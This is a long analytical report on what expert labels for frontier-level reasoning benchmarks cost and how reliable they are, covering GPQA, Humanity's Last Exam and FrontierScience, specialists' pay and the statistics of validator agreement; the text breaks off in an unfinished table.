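# The cost and reliability of expert labels for frontier-level reasoning questions

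## What it takes to label a hard reasoning question

An expert label is a specialist's judgement about a question, usually the correct answer, that people or programs without the specialist's knowledge can use. Developers of AI language models depend on these labels to measure how well a model reasons, and many methods of training a model to reason also need them. Almost any adult can label a school arithmetic problem, but only people who work in the field can label frontier-level questions, which are near the limit of what specialists can solve. Answering one question may take them hours or days, and the answer may still be wrong.

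Several researchers doubt that human labelling can continue at this level. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes human annotation as high-quality but prohibitively expensive and hard to scale. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that people can no longer reliably produce verified questions and answers that challenge the best models.

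### A question and its labels

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample physics question about two masses, M₁ and M₂, that circle their common centre of mass at a distance R from each other. The coordinate system rotates with them, so both appear to rest on the x-axis. M₂ makes up a fraction α of the total mass. Where on the negative x-axis can a third mass also stay at rest? The answer needs only the constant term and the term in α. Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, class this as an olympiad problem; its topic, the restricted three-body problem, is also taught in graduate mechanics courses.

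The question's reference answer, which counts as correct when someone marks a model's answer, is x = −R(1 + 5α/12). A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its answer key is the full set of reference answers.

An item can have a third part, the explanation: written reasoning that shows why the reference answer is correct. Some papers call it the rationale. Contributors to FrontierScience had to supply one for every question, but the paper prints this sample without it, so it has to be worked out from the forces. With the origin at the centre of mass, M₁ sits at −αR and M₂ at (1 − α)R. Let the third mass sit at −rR. Both of the others pull it towards the centre, and together they must supply exactly the force that keeps it turning with the frame. After division by the common factors, that condition reads

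(1 − α)/(r − α)² + α/(r + 1 − α)² = r.

If α is zero, r is 1. For small α, we can write r = 1 + cα and drop higher powers of α. The left side becomes 1 + (5/4 − 2c)α and the right side becomes 1 + cα, so c = 5/12.

A label, in the general sense, is any judgement an annotator attaches to an item, whether a reference answer, an explanation or a verdict on someone else's reasoning. A step label is a verdict on one step of a solution rather than on its final answer. An annotator who accepts the force equation above and rejects the expansion after it has given two step labels.

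The writer composes the question and its answer. A validator is someone other than the writer who answers or checks the question. In FrontierScience, validators read the question, the answer and the explanation, and a question was removed if a validator and the writer could not agree. At least one validator reviewed each Olympiad question, and at least two reviewed each research question. Experts in each field then looked over the whole set.

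When opinions conflict, a project may also appoint an adjudicator to weigh the evidence and rule on the item. In *HLE-Verified*, a re-examination of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave this role to experts on their own staff, who saw the verdicts of outside specialists and repeated attempts at the question by several models. These adjudicators could also mark an item "uncertain", for instance when specialists still disagreed or a ruling needed knowledge that nobody on the project had.

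Zhai and colleagues judged the three parts separately. A question is valid if it is consistent and specific enough to have a definite solution, with every assumption either stated or standard in the field. An answer is valid if it is correct for the question as worded, including units and format. An explanation is valid if its reasoning is sound and leads to that answer. The physics question leaves an assumption unstated, that the third mass is too light to disturb the other two. A physicist supplies this without noticing, and a validator has to decide whether every competent reader would. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), another reasoning benchmark, used a similar division. Its 17 annotators, all with at least a master's degree, decided separately whether a question was trivial, whether its answer was well defined and whether the reasoning was correct.

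Expert agreement is the share of questions on which validators with the right training reach the writer's answer. The label error rate is the share of questions that are defective or have a wrong reference answer. The two measures can differ because a validator may answer a sound question incorrectly, which lowers agreement even though the label is correct, or repeat the writer's mistake, which hides a label error. A usable question is one that passes validation and enters the final set.

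### What the labels are for

The oldest use of labels is to mark models' answers. A program or a second model compares each answer with the answer key and reports the share that match. A single expression can't serve as the answer key for open-ended research questions, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with a ten-point rubric that gives credit for intermediate steps as well as the result and counts seven points as a success.

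Labels also give models something to imitate. A specialist's explanation can serve as a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model produces, or learns to imitate, on the way to an answer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate the human-written reasoning that accompanies each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

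In reinforcement learning on answers, a model attempts a question many times. A program scores each attempt by whether its final answer matches the reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, but if the reference answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for giving that wrong answer. The score is a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that a program computes by comparing an answer with a reference, running tests or checking a formal proof.

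The formula with 5/12 in it appears in ordinary treatments of the three-body problem, so a model could recall it. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, require problems whose answers nobody could guess or remember despite faulty reasoning, but they concede that they cannot enforce this strictly. Anyone who wants to know whether the model reasoned correctly has to read the trace or find someone who can.

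A benchmark can work with a few hundred labeled questions, while training generally needs many more. The survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* notes that training takes terabytes of data, far more than people could annotate by hand. That figure overstates the difficulty of labeling reasoning questions, because most of that data is ordinary text that nobody labels.

### Solving, writing, checking and explaining

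Expert labelling can involve four different tasks, though discussions often treat them as one. Solving a question means finding the answer from the question alone. Writing one means producing a question whose answer the writer knows. Checking means deciding whether a proposed answer is right, and explaining means setting out why.

In the physics example, solving the problem takes a correct picture of the rotating frame and a careful expansion, but anyone with the force equation can check an answer on a pocket calculator. For α = 0.01, the reference answer gives r = 1.00417, and the left side of the equation also comes to 1.00417. A proposed answer of −R(1 − 7α/12), which comes from measuring the distance from M₁ instead of from the centre of mass, fails because it gives r = 0.99417 and a left side of 1.02465.

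A person can also get the right answer without being able to explain it. Given the same equation and the same α, a root-finding program returns r = 1.00417. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives 0.417, and a user who recognizes the fraction will write down 5/12, which is correct, without knowing where the 5 comes from.

The writer has to make sure the question has only one correct answer. Without the condition that x is negative, there would be two more equilibrium points on the axis, and without the instruction to stop at the term in α, there would be no single expression to grade answers against. But a writer, unlike a solver, can start from a result they already have, as researchers do when they turn a step of their own work into a question.

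Checking an answer can take almost as much work as solving the question. One of the biology samples in FrontierScience describes how two drugs change the length of the RNA made from a gene, and asks what causes the change. The reference answer is the speed at which RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, moves along the gene. A validator can't check this by substituting it into an equation, and has to consider what else the drugs do to the cell and rule out those explanations, which is most of the work of solving the question. In mathematics, Marro and colleagues contrast confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout with checking whether one disputed step follows from the step before. The second may be possible even when no one can do the first.

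The same authors offer some evidence that these abilities are also partly separate in models. They had eight models write questions for one another and criticise one another's answers. The models' ranking as solvers correlated only moderately with their ranking as setters and critics (0.69, where 1 would mean the same order). The estimate is rough because it rests on only eight models, and the second ranking combines writing good questions with finding errors. Still, skill at one of these tasks does not reliably predict skill at another, so a price or an error rate measured for one should not be applied to the others.

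### From crowd workers to specialists

For most of the 2010s, labelling mainly required enough people. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show, and SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about passages of text, relied on crowd workers. These are people without special training who do small paid tasks online. They needed only to see and read, and organisers could settle a doubtful item by asking a few more of them. Early reasoning datasets used school-level questions, such as the American grade-school science questions in ARC. Marro and colleagues describe how mathematics benchmarks then moved, in about five years, from grade-school arithmetic through competition problems to the research-level questions of FrontierMath. They argue that crowdsourcing fails for research-level questions because the expertise is rare and nobody can cheaply verify the submissions.

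Specialists took over the work of writing and labelling hard questions. For *ExpertQA* (2023), 524 experts in 32 fields wrote 2,177 questions from their professional work and then judged AI systems' answers. These were requests for information, and many had no single short correct answer. For GPQA, from the same year, specialists with PhD-level training wrote multiple-choice science questions with definite answers. Humanity's Last Exam collected its 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors and required a detailed rationale with each (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). FrontierScience recruited 42 former olympiad medallists or team coaches for one half and 45 working scientists for the other. Each task in the scientists' half should take at least three to five hours.

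"Graduate-level" and "research-level" are loose terms. Chung and colleagues make them more precise with a five-level scale, on which a problem at the first four levels could appear in a student's homework or exam, and one at the fifth could be a nontrivial step in a publication. Some items are now at the top of that scale. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) includes a physics problem whose solver must find an earlier paper, reconstruct its calculation and then carry out a new one numerically. *TheoPhysEval* estimates, without having timed anyone, that only a small number of experts could have done this before modern AI agents, and that it would have taken them several days.

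Hase and colleagues list five reasons a question can be hard. It may require special training, take a long time to answer, leave people unsure of their own answers, divide people of similar expertise who agree that a right answer exists, or be answerable only by a method that is costly or unreliable, such as an experiment. Some of these make a label expensive and others make it doubtful, and a frontier-level question can have all five. This makes it difficult to give a model a good training signal, because it is hard to tell whether its outputs are correct. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem.

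### The argument in six premises

The claim that human labelling becomes impractical at this level rests on six premises.

1. Few people can label such questions, and their time is expensive. Moving to harder questions shrinks the pool of labellers and lengthens the work on each item.

2. Specialists disagree, so one opinion does not settle an answer. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level experts checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialties, and on claims with a known verdict they were right only 60.8% of the time. The study concludes that having several experts judge each claim is impractical, because expertise is so fragmented. Its experts were verifying statements in long reports within a limited time, which is some distance from solving a self-contained problem.

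3. Selecting for difficulty raises the share of wrong answers. Many benchmarks apply a model filter, the rule that a question is accepted only if current models fail to give its reference answer. A model can fail because the question is hard, or because the reference answer is wrong. Had the physics writer recorded −R(1 − 7α/12), every model that solved the problem correctly would have "failed", and the item would have passed the filter.

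4. Sound explanations are harder to obtain than correct answers. An answer is one object, whereas an explanation can go wrong at any step and still arrive at the right place.

5. Checking given reasoning is itself expensive. Chung and colleagues report that with long chains of reasoning experts often have to work through the solution in detail themselves before they can spot an error. If so, having a model write the explanation saves less than it appears to.

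6. No other source of labels removes the need for experts. The candidates include programs that check answers or formal proofs, models that judge other models, and training on easier questions that people can label reliably.

The first five premises concern how much a correct label costs, and the sixth concerns whether anyone has to pay for one. Each could be false while others hold. For example, specialists might be scarce but still agree, or explanations might be poor even though the answer key is sound. The following sections test each premise in turn.

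## Who can label such questions, and what their time costs

Few people can label frontier-level questions, and their time is expensive. How few depends on what qualifies someone, and a doctorate in the field is a poor guide. One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), filed under ecology, asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in the tail of hummingbirds. Most people with a doctorate in ecology have never had a reason to learn this. Another sample question asks for every closed syllable in a verse of the Psalms, according to recent research on the Tiberian pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. It names four of the scholars, and a Hebraist who works on something else would have to read their research before giving an opinion.

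GPQA reports a milder form of the problem. Its specialists answered one another's questions, and even two people from the same subfield could know different things.

Counting the people with the right degree is therefore misleading. HLE's 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, with at most 25 questions per subject on average, so a good specialist can help with only about 1% of the benchmark. *Classroom Final Exam* had 17 annotators for more than 20 subjects, so some of them must have covered more than one. This is workable for university exam problems, because a physicist can usually follow an exam problem in electrical engineering, but it is much less safe for questions taken from recent research.

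Organisers can test people instead of relying on their degrees. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for *GDPval*, a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, such as law and nursing. Candidates needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and then went through a video interview, a background check, some training and a quiz. Those accepted had worked for 14 years on average. At research level, though, only another specialist could write and mark the quiz.

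The best-qualified people also tend to be busy. GPQA's organisers found that most people with deep expertise already had good jobs and were not looking for extra income, so the project had to rely on their interest in helping to evaluate AI. Some of the mathematicians and physicists whom benchmark organisers would most like to recruit also get very large offers from quantitative trading firms, though most scientists do not. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* cites a recruiting firm's figure of $450,000 to $650,000 for the first year's pay of people with doctorates in machine learning and related fields who join such firms. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, that comes to $225 to $325 an hour.

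### Prizes and authorship

HLE's organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, offered prizes instead of wages. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

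Few of them can have done it for the money. There were only 550 prizes, so at least 1,950 of the public questions earned their writers nothing except authorship. About 13,000 questions got past the model filter and went to human reviewers, which makes the average prize per reviewed question $38. Someone who spent an hour on each would have earned well under half of what GPQA paid. A confident contributor may have expected to win one of the larger prizes, so the average understates what the pool was worth to the best people. Still, authorship probably did more of the work. (The paper eventually appeared in *Nature*, which nobody could have known when they sent in their questions.)

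It is hard to offer experts public credit for writing training data, because companies usually keep that data secret. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists and sells their work to AI developers. Several hundred people were writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, and each task took several hours. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client", and one worker never learned whose model she was training or what the project was for. A professor who wants credit for a clever question would not get it on such a project, so the remaining incentive is pay.

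### The cost of a usable question

The labour cost of a usable question depends on how long people work on it and how many questions fail. If C is the cost per usable question, then

C = r(t_w + n·t_v) / y

where r is the hourly pay, t_w is the number of hours it takes to write a question, n is the number of validators, t_v is the number of hours each validator spends, and y is the share of written questions that survive. Dividing by y spreads the cost of the rejected questions over the ones that the project keeps.

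GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, without the lead organiser's salary, and paid almost $100 an hour. Its organisers give a rough breakdown of the time. Writing a question took 30 minutes. Two specialists then validated it for 15 minutes each, and three non-experts spent 20 minutes each trying to answer it. The non-experts were there to show that an outsider could not easily find the answer. The total is two hours:

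0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.33 ≈ 2 hours, or about $200 a question.

At about $200 a question, before any are rejected, $120,000 pays for about 600 questions. Specialists agreed with the writer on about 74% of the questions, after a correction for specialists who admitted a mistake. If only those questions counted as usable, the price would rise to about $270 each.

Half of the $200 went to non-experts, who could not label the question, and the other $100 went to the writer and the two specialist validators. The total is somewhat low, because the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on average, partly out of interest and partly because correct answers earned large bonuses. Using 35 minutes instead of 20 for each non-expert raises the total to 2.75 hours, or $275.

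Fifteen minutes is very little time to check a hard question. GPQA's organisers acknowledge that they could have had specialists spend much longer on each one, and that the project would then have cost high six figures or even seven. An invented example shows how quickly the price rises. Suppose that a research-level question takes 8 hours to write, that two validators need 8 hours each, that everyone earns $150 an hour, and that half of the questions survive. Then

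C = 150 × (8 + 2 × 8) / 0.5 = $7,200.

These figures are only an illustration, and no project has reported them. Eight hours is longer than the minimum of three to five hours that a research task in FrontierScience should take, and shorter than the several days that *TheoPhysEval* estimates for its hardest physics problem.

The invented question costs 36 times as much as one of GPQA's. Higher pay accounts for a factor of only 1.5, rejected questions for 2, and longer hours for 12. An organiser who wants to save money should therefore look first at how people spend their time. For instance, the calculation assumes that both validators work on every question. If the first validator rejected all the bad questions and the second never saw them, the cost would fall to $6,000.

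The share of questions that survives is likely to shrink as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, trains models for Surge AI, another supplier of training data. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest version of ChatGPT and gets an answer in half an hour. If the project rejects questions that models can solve and that answer is right, his work on the problem is wasted.

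Questions that fail the filter are never validated, so the cost estimate needs separate terms for failing the filter and failing validation. Suppose that one question in five passes the filter, roughly the proportion of attempts that passed at HLE, and that half of those survive validation. Each usable question then requires writing ten questions, which takes 80 hours, and validating two, which takes 32. The example question now costs $16,800, most of which pays for writing problems that turned out to be too easy. Writers can reduce this loss by trying a rough version on a model before they finish it, and many of HLE's attempts were probably quick revisions of this kind.

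### Hours in real projects

HLE's prize money comes to $200 per public question, which coincidentally matches GPQA's figure. GPQA's $200 paid for about two hours of work, while HLE's $200 excludes the labour of the reviewers, all of whom had graduate degrees, and most of the writers' labour.

At GPQA's times and pay, that labour was worth roughly $390 to $650 for each public question, not counting the second round of review. Writing 13,000 questions at half an hour each would cost $650,000. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round, which would add $325,000 to $975,000 at 15 minutes a review. The true value is probably higher, because many HLE questions must have taken longer than half an hour to write.

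Reusing existing questions does not always save expert time. The problems in *Classroom Final Exam* came from university courses, where instructors had already written them, solved them and set them to students. The 17 annotators still spent 945 hours on screening, revision and quality checks to produce 449 problems, or 2.1 hours per problem kept. This is slightly more than writing and validation together took for GPQA. The annotators spent some of that time on problems they rejected and some on checking the steps of each solution, which GPQA's validators did not have to do. At GPQA's rate of pay, review alone would have cost about $210 per problem kept.

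GDPval's tasks are larger. A professional needs 7 hours on average to complete one, although half of the 1,320 tasks take 4 hours or less and the longest takes 605 hours. Each task also went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. For the 220 tasks they published, Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the work takes 404 minutes and costs $361 on average, or about $54 an hour. They used the median American wage for each occupation, which they say probably understates the market price of people with so much experience. At $150 an hour, 404 minutes of work would cost about $1,010, not counting the reviews.

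These are professional tasks such as drafting a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet, and few are at the limit of what specialists can do. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders who saw a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average to judge the work, a little over a quarter of the time it takes to do the task. A validator who only has to judge finished work may therefore need much less than the 8 hours in the invented example, at least when the work can be judged without redoing it.

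The measurement also shows how much professional time grading takes without an answer key. The tasks have no single correct answer, so graders compared each model's work with a professional's. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. If graders made each comparison separately, testing one model took about 2,000 hours, and each new model will take as long. A reference answer takes more work to establish, but a program can then use it to mark any number of models.

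### What specialists earn

In October 2026, recruiters were offering $170 an hour to experts in condensed matter physics, up to $120 to software engineers and up to $400 to attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report. The physicists' rate is the most relevant to frontier-level reasoning and is close to the $150 in the invented example.

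Most of the other figures come from Mercor. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's job listings in January ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts, and that the company claimed an average of $86 on its website. When Dagens PS checked the site after June, the claimed average was $111. Brendan Foody, the chief executive, has put it at about $125. Nobody outside the company has confirmed any of these averages. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 for all AI training work, including simple labelling, so specialists seem to earn three or four times as much as the typical worker.

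The rates follow what people could earn in their own professions more closely than the difficulty of the questions. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that a dermatologist could make up to $250 an hour through Mercor and a poet up to $150. The poet's rate is not far below the condensed matter physicist's, although the physicist may need eight hours to derive a result before judging it and the poet does not. Some laboratories also hire directly. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok* reports that xAI, which develops the Grok models, offered finance experts with a master's degree up to $100 an hour.

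Advertisements tend to show the top of the pay range. An Italian lawyer who works for Mercor told Fast Company that his assignments start at around $80 an hour, a fifth of the highest rate offered to American attorneys. A doctor said the hourly pay matched his salary as a physician. In both cases, as Dagens PS relays them, the work pays decently but not enough to make someone give up a good job.

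A laboratory that buys labels through an agency pays more than the specialist receives. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites a Mercor financial document showing that about two-thirds of the company's revenue goes to its contractors. At that margin, a client would pay about $1.50 for each dollar of specialist pay, and the invented question would cost a laboratory about $10,800.

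The same document is the best available source on what laboratories spend. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, cites an analyst at the research firm PitchBook who values the industry at $17 billion or more.

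Only part of this money pays for hard reasoning questions, and none of these sources reports that part separately. Mercor's contractors also include comedians and wine experts, and many of the contractors grade the tone or usefulness of a chatbot's reply. The totals show that laboratories are willing to pay for specialists on a large scale, but the cost of a frontier-level label cannot be calculated from them.

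### Specialists who use AI to do the work

All these calculations assume that people spend the hours they bill thinking about the question. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI. A company spokeswoman told Mint that Mercor had caught some contractors doing this, but she gave no number, so her statement can't be used to estimate how common the practice is among people hired for their expertise. A contractor with a second computer would presumably be harder to catch.

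Accusations of cheating may also be wrong. Dagens PS mentions a worker who denies cheating but says a company closed their account for it and left $3,000 of work unpaid. A company that polices its specialists too strictly may lose some honest ones, who are hard to replace.

Deadlines make the temptation stronger. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. She then received no pay for tasks that ran over. Her work was not frontier-level reasoning, but a validator who has two hours for a question that needs eight faces the same choice between working unpaid, guessing and asking a model.

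The damage depends on the annotator's task. A validator who should solve a question independently may instead copy the answer from a model that was used to filter the questions. The copied answer will usually differ from the reference answer, because the filter keeps questions on which the two differ. The project may then throw out a sound question, which lowers y and raises the cost of the rest. If two validators copy from the same model, they may agree against the writer, and the organisers will count one model's mistake as two expert opinions.

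The problem is harder to notice in explanations. A writer who knows the reference answer can ask a model for reasoning that leads to it. The result may read well even if a step is false, and only someone who checks the steps will find the error.

It is fine for experts to use a model openly. The adjudicators in *HLE-Verified* could see several models' attempts as they worked, and a specialist who uses a model to find a paper or check an integral may produce a better label in less time. But the organisers need to know, because otherwise they can't tell how many independent opinions they have paid for.

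### Money or people

One objection to the first premise is that the companies that need the labels can easily afford them. xAI alone has raised more than $42 billion, according to Entrepreneur. A benchmark of 1,000 questions at $7,200 each would cost $7.2 million, less than 0.02% of that amount. Even at ten times the price, no large laboratory would have to give up testing its models for lack of money.

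The objection is much weaker for anyone else. GPQA's $120,000 budget would pay for 16 of the invented questions, too few for a useful benchmark. A university group that wants to test models independently at this level needs either a wealthy sponsor or hundreds of volunteers, and HLE had both.

It also weakens when the labels are for training. A set of 100,000 questions at $7,200 each would cost $720 million, more than Mercor's entire revenue in the first half of 2026. A large laboratory could still afford this but would want good evidence that the model improved enough to justify the cost. Finding enough people might be harder. At 48 hours of labour per usable question, the set would take 4.8 million hours. If each specialist worked five hours a week for 50 weeks, the project would need 19,200 of them, about 20 times as many as contributed to HLE.

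Evidence conflicts on whether such people are in short supply. Foody says that demand from AI laboratories is three to four times what Mercor can supply, but he has an interest in saying so, since scarcity supports his prices. Other evidence suggests there is no shortage. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, and bianet found people with doctorates complaining on Reddit that they could not get a contract. In 凤凰网's account, the worker's first project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation some days later. Newsbomb's *Έχει διδακτορικό από το Πρίνστον, αλλά δεν μπορεί να βρει δουλειά*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article, describes a chemical engineer with a doctorate from Princeton who has applied for more than 2,300 jobs since 2024. He trained AI systems in engineering and fluid mechanics for a while, but that work also stopped.

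Mercor's own figures also suggest that higher pay brings in more labour. In January it claimed to pay out about $2 million a day at an average of $86 an hour, which is about 23,000 hours of work a day. Its later claim of more than $4 million a day at $111 an hour implies at least 36,000 hours. Hours rose by about 55% in less than a year, while average pay rose by 29%. These are rounded company figures, and the mix of work may have changed. The financial document partly supports them, since revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, and two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day.

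Specialists' hours are not interchangeable, so Mercor's contractors can't produce the 750 invented questions a day that would be possible if all of those 36,000 hours came from the right specialists. Scale AI's *Expert AI Training Data* advertises millions of experts in more than 370 fields, but a field is far wider than the knowledge needed for one frontier-level question. An unemployed chemical engineer can't validate a question on Hebrew syllables, and may not be able to validate one on a branch of chemical engineering he has never studied. Some specialists can therefore be scarce even when there is a surplus of people with doctorates.

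The first premise is right about the very top experts but too pessimistic about most of those below them. For questions that thousands of people could answer with a few hours' work, such as much of what graduate students learn, the limit is money, and laboratories have shown they will spend it. For questions at the frontier of a subject, higher pay may persuade a specialist to give up an evening, but training another specialist takes years. If only five people in the world can answer a question, a project with one writer and two validators needs three of them.

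## What agreement between experts shows about an answer

After a project has found a writer and two validators for a question, it still has to decide what to conclude from their answers. The second premise is that specialists disagree, so one specialist's opinion is not enough to establish an answer. How much this matters depends on why they disagree.

### Why a validator and a writer differ

A validator may reach a different answer because the reference answer is wrong, because the question has no single answer, or because the validator made a mistake. In the physics question about two orbiting masses, for example, the writer could have recorded the wrong formula or forgotten to ask for a point on the negative x-axis, or the validator could have dropped a sign in the expansion.

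When a validator's answer differs from the key, the organisers should correct the key if it is wrong, reword the question if it is unclear, and ignore the validator if the validator is wrong, but they cannot tell from the mismatch alone which of these applies. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a grading program may also raise a false alarm by rejecting a correct answer because its format differs from the key's.

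*From Small to Large* (2026) gives a rough idea of the proportions, although the disagreement was between models. Four leading models gave conflicting answers to 445 medical questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, then checked the answer key without seeing the four models' answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend the key against each objection. Objections survived on 60 questions. Of these, 39 were ambiguous or flawed, 15 had an equally good alternative answer, 4 had a wrong reference answer and 2 had an outdated one. The reviews upheld the key on the other 385, so at least one of the four models was wrong on each of those. Questions without a unique answer outnumbered those with wrong or outdated reference answers by nine to one. Clinicians have not yet reviewed the flagged questions, and a model that audits an answer key may share the blind spots of the models that disagreed with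 it.

### GPQA's two agreement rates

GPQA's validators chose the writer's answer on 65% of all the questions the project collected. The organisers read the validators' responses to the other 35% and found that in a quarter of these cases, the validator acknowledged or described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74%.

The organisers therefore expected up to 26% of the collected questions to contain mistakes. The true share could be lower, because a validator can be wrong without noticing. It could also be higher, because validators could only recognise a mistake of their own after learning the writer's answer, and some may have deferred to a colleague who had spent longer on the question.

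Most developers now report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both validators chose the writer's answer, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get it wrong, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes. This rule excludes every question to which a specialist had an unresolved objection, so one might expect all 198 to be sound.

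A validator can agree with the recorded answer even when it is wrong. GPQA's questions have four options, so a pure guess matches the recorded answer a quarter of the time. A validator can also choose that answer for a bad reason, or share a misconception with the writer. GPQA suggests that such false matches are rare but does not measure them. The only method it identifies for measuring them is to have writers and validators talk through each question.

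In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), all the contributors to a set of mathematics questions could see one another's questions and solutions, along with the models' answers. According to the paper, this started discussions that in several cases led to corrections, some of them of major errors.

Better evidence on how often people agree for different reasons comes from a much easier task. In natural language inference, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted annotators' written explanations into eight kinds of reasoning and scored how far the kinds overlapped. In one dataset, the score was 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.56 when they split two against two. In another, the scores were 0.62 and 0.60, so the annotators' reasoning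 overlapped barely more when they agreed on the label. A matching answer is therefore weak evidence that the validator solved the problem in the way the writer had in mind, although two different arguments can both be sound.

### A misworded question that experts could answer

Critics online singled out a GPQA question about Kraus operators, which are matrices that describe how noise changes a quantum state. These operators belong to the noisy process, called a channel, but the question asked about the Kraus operators of a state, which makes no sense if read literally.

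The first validator did not object to this. They admitted a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and said they liked the question. They also pointed out that a solver could find the answer by eliminating the options that failed the conditions for Kraus operators. The second validator noticed the wording and suggested an improvement, but GPQA revised each question only once, after the first validation, so the error stayed. A physicist who contacted the organisers after publication could also tell that the recorded answer was right.

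The organisers also say the question has a wrong coefficient. If q is the strength of the noise, they say the first operator should have √(3/4 − 3q/4) instead of √(1 − 3q/4). This correction looks doubtful, because the squares of the four coefficients must add up to 1 for noise of this kind. In the usual description, each of the other three coefficients is √(q/4), so the squares add up to (1 − 3q/4) + 3q/4 = 1 in the writer's version but only 3/4 in the corrected one. Unless the question defined the noise in an unusual way, the writer had this part right. Even after several experts have looked at a question, it can be hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

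The question is invalid under Zhai and colleagues' definition because its wording is inconsistent. But people who understand the subject can work out what the writer meant, so the question can still separate them from people who don't, and it counts as a success in an agreement rate.

### What two matching answers are worth

Let p be the chance that a reference answer is right before anyone checks it, a the chance that a validator matches a right answer, and b the chance that a validator matches a wrong one. A question with no single answer counts as having a wrong one. If two validators work independently and both match, the chance that the reference answer is right is

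pa² / (pa² + (1 − p)b²).

The numerator is the share of all questions that have a right answer and pass both validators. The denominator adds the share that have a wrong answer and pass both.

If p = 0.75, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, then 75 out of 100 questions have a right answer, and both validators match 48 of them. Of the 25 with a wrong answer, both match only 1. The project therefore keeps 49 questions, and 98% of them have a right answer. With a single validator, it would keep 65 questions, and 60 of them (92%) would have a right answer.

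GPQA's uncorrected agreement rate was also 65%, so these values are plausible for it, but others fit equally well. If 90% of the reference answers were right and validators matched a right answer only 70% of the time, they would also agree with the writer on 65% of questions. A single agreement rate therefore can't show how much disagreement comes from bad questions and how much from validators' mistakes. Knowing how often both validators match the reference answer would help, because they do so on 49% of questions in the first case and about 44% in the second.

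Under the same values, GPQA's corrected rate of 74% may be close to the truth partly by luck. The 65 matches per 100 questions would include 5 on wrong answers. Validators would also have made 15 mistakes on sound questions and admitted to about 9 of them. The corrected figure would then wrongly include 5 questions and leave out about 6 sound ones, and these two errors would nearly cancel.

This level of reliability is expensive because 27 of the 51 questions that the project rejects were sound. At the hours and pay in the invented research-level example, each surviving question costs about $3,700 with one validator. Adding a second, who sees only the questions whose answers the first one matched, raises the cost to about $6,500 and reduces the share of wrong answers from 8% to 2%. The extra $2,800 per question may be worth paying for a benchmark, but less obviously for a large training set.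 An adjudicator who examined the disagreements could recover some of the 27 sound questions. Diamond's rule already allows this when a validator's mistake is demonstrable.

### When experts share a mistake

The result depends heavily on b. If a misconception is so common in the field that each validator has an even chance of matching a wrong answer (b = 0.5), the chance that a question with two matches is right falls to about 88%. The rate at which a single validator agrees with the writer rises from 65% to about 73%, so organisers who looked only at that rate would conclude that their questions had improved.

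Agreement can be weaker evidence if the validators' mistakes are not independent. Suppose half of the wrong reference answers come from an error in the standard textbook that every validator repeats, and no validator matches the other half. Each validator still matches half of the wrong answers, but they all match the same half. The table shows the chance that a reference answer is right after one, two or three validators have matched it, with p and a as before.

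| How validators treat wrong answers | One match | Two matches | Three matches |
|---|---|---|---|
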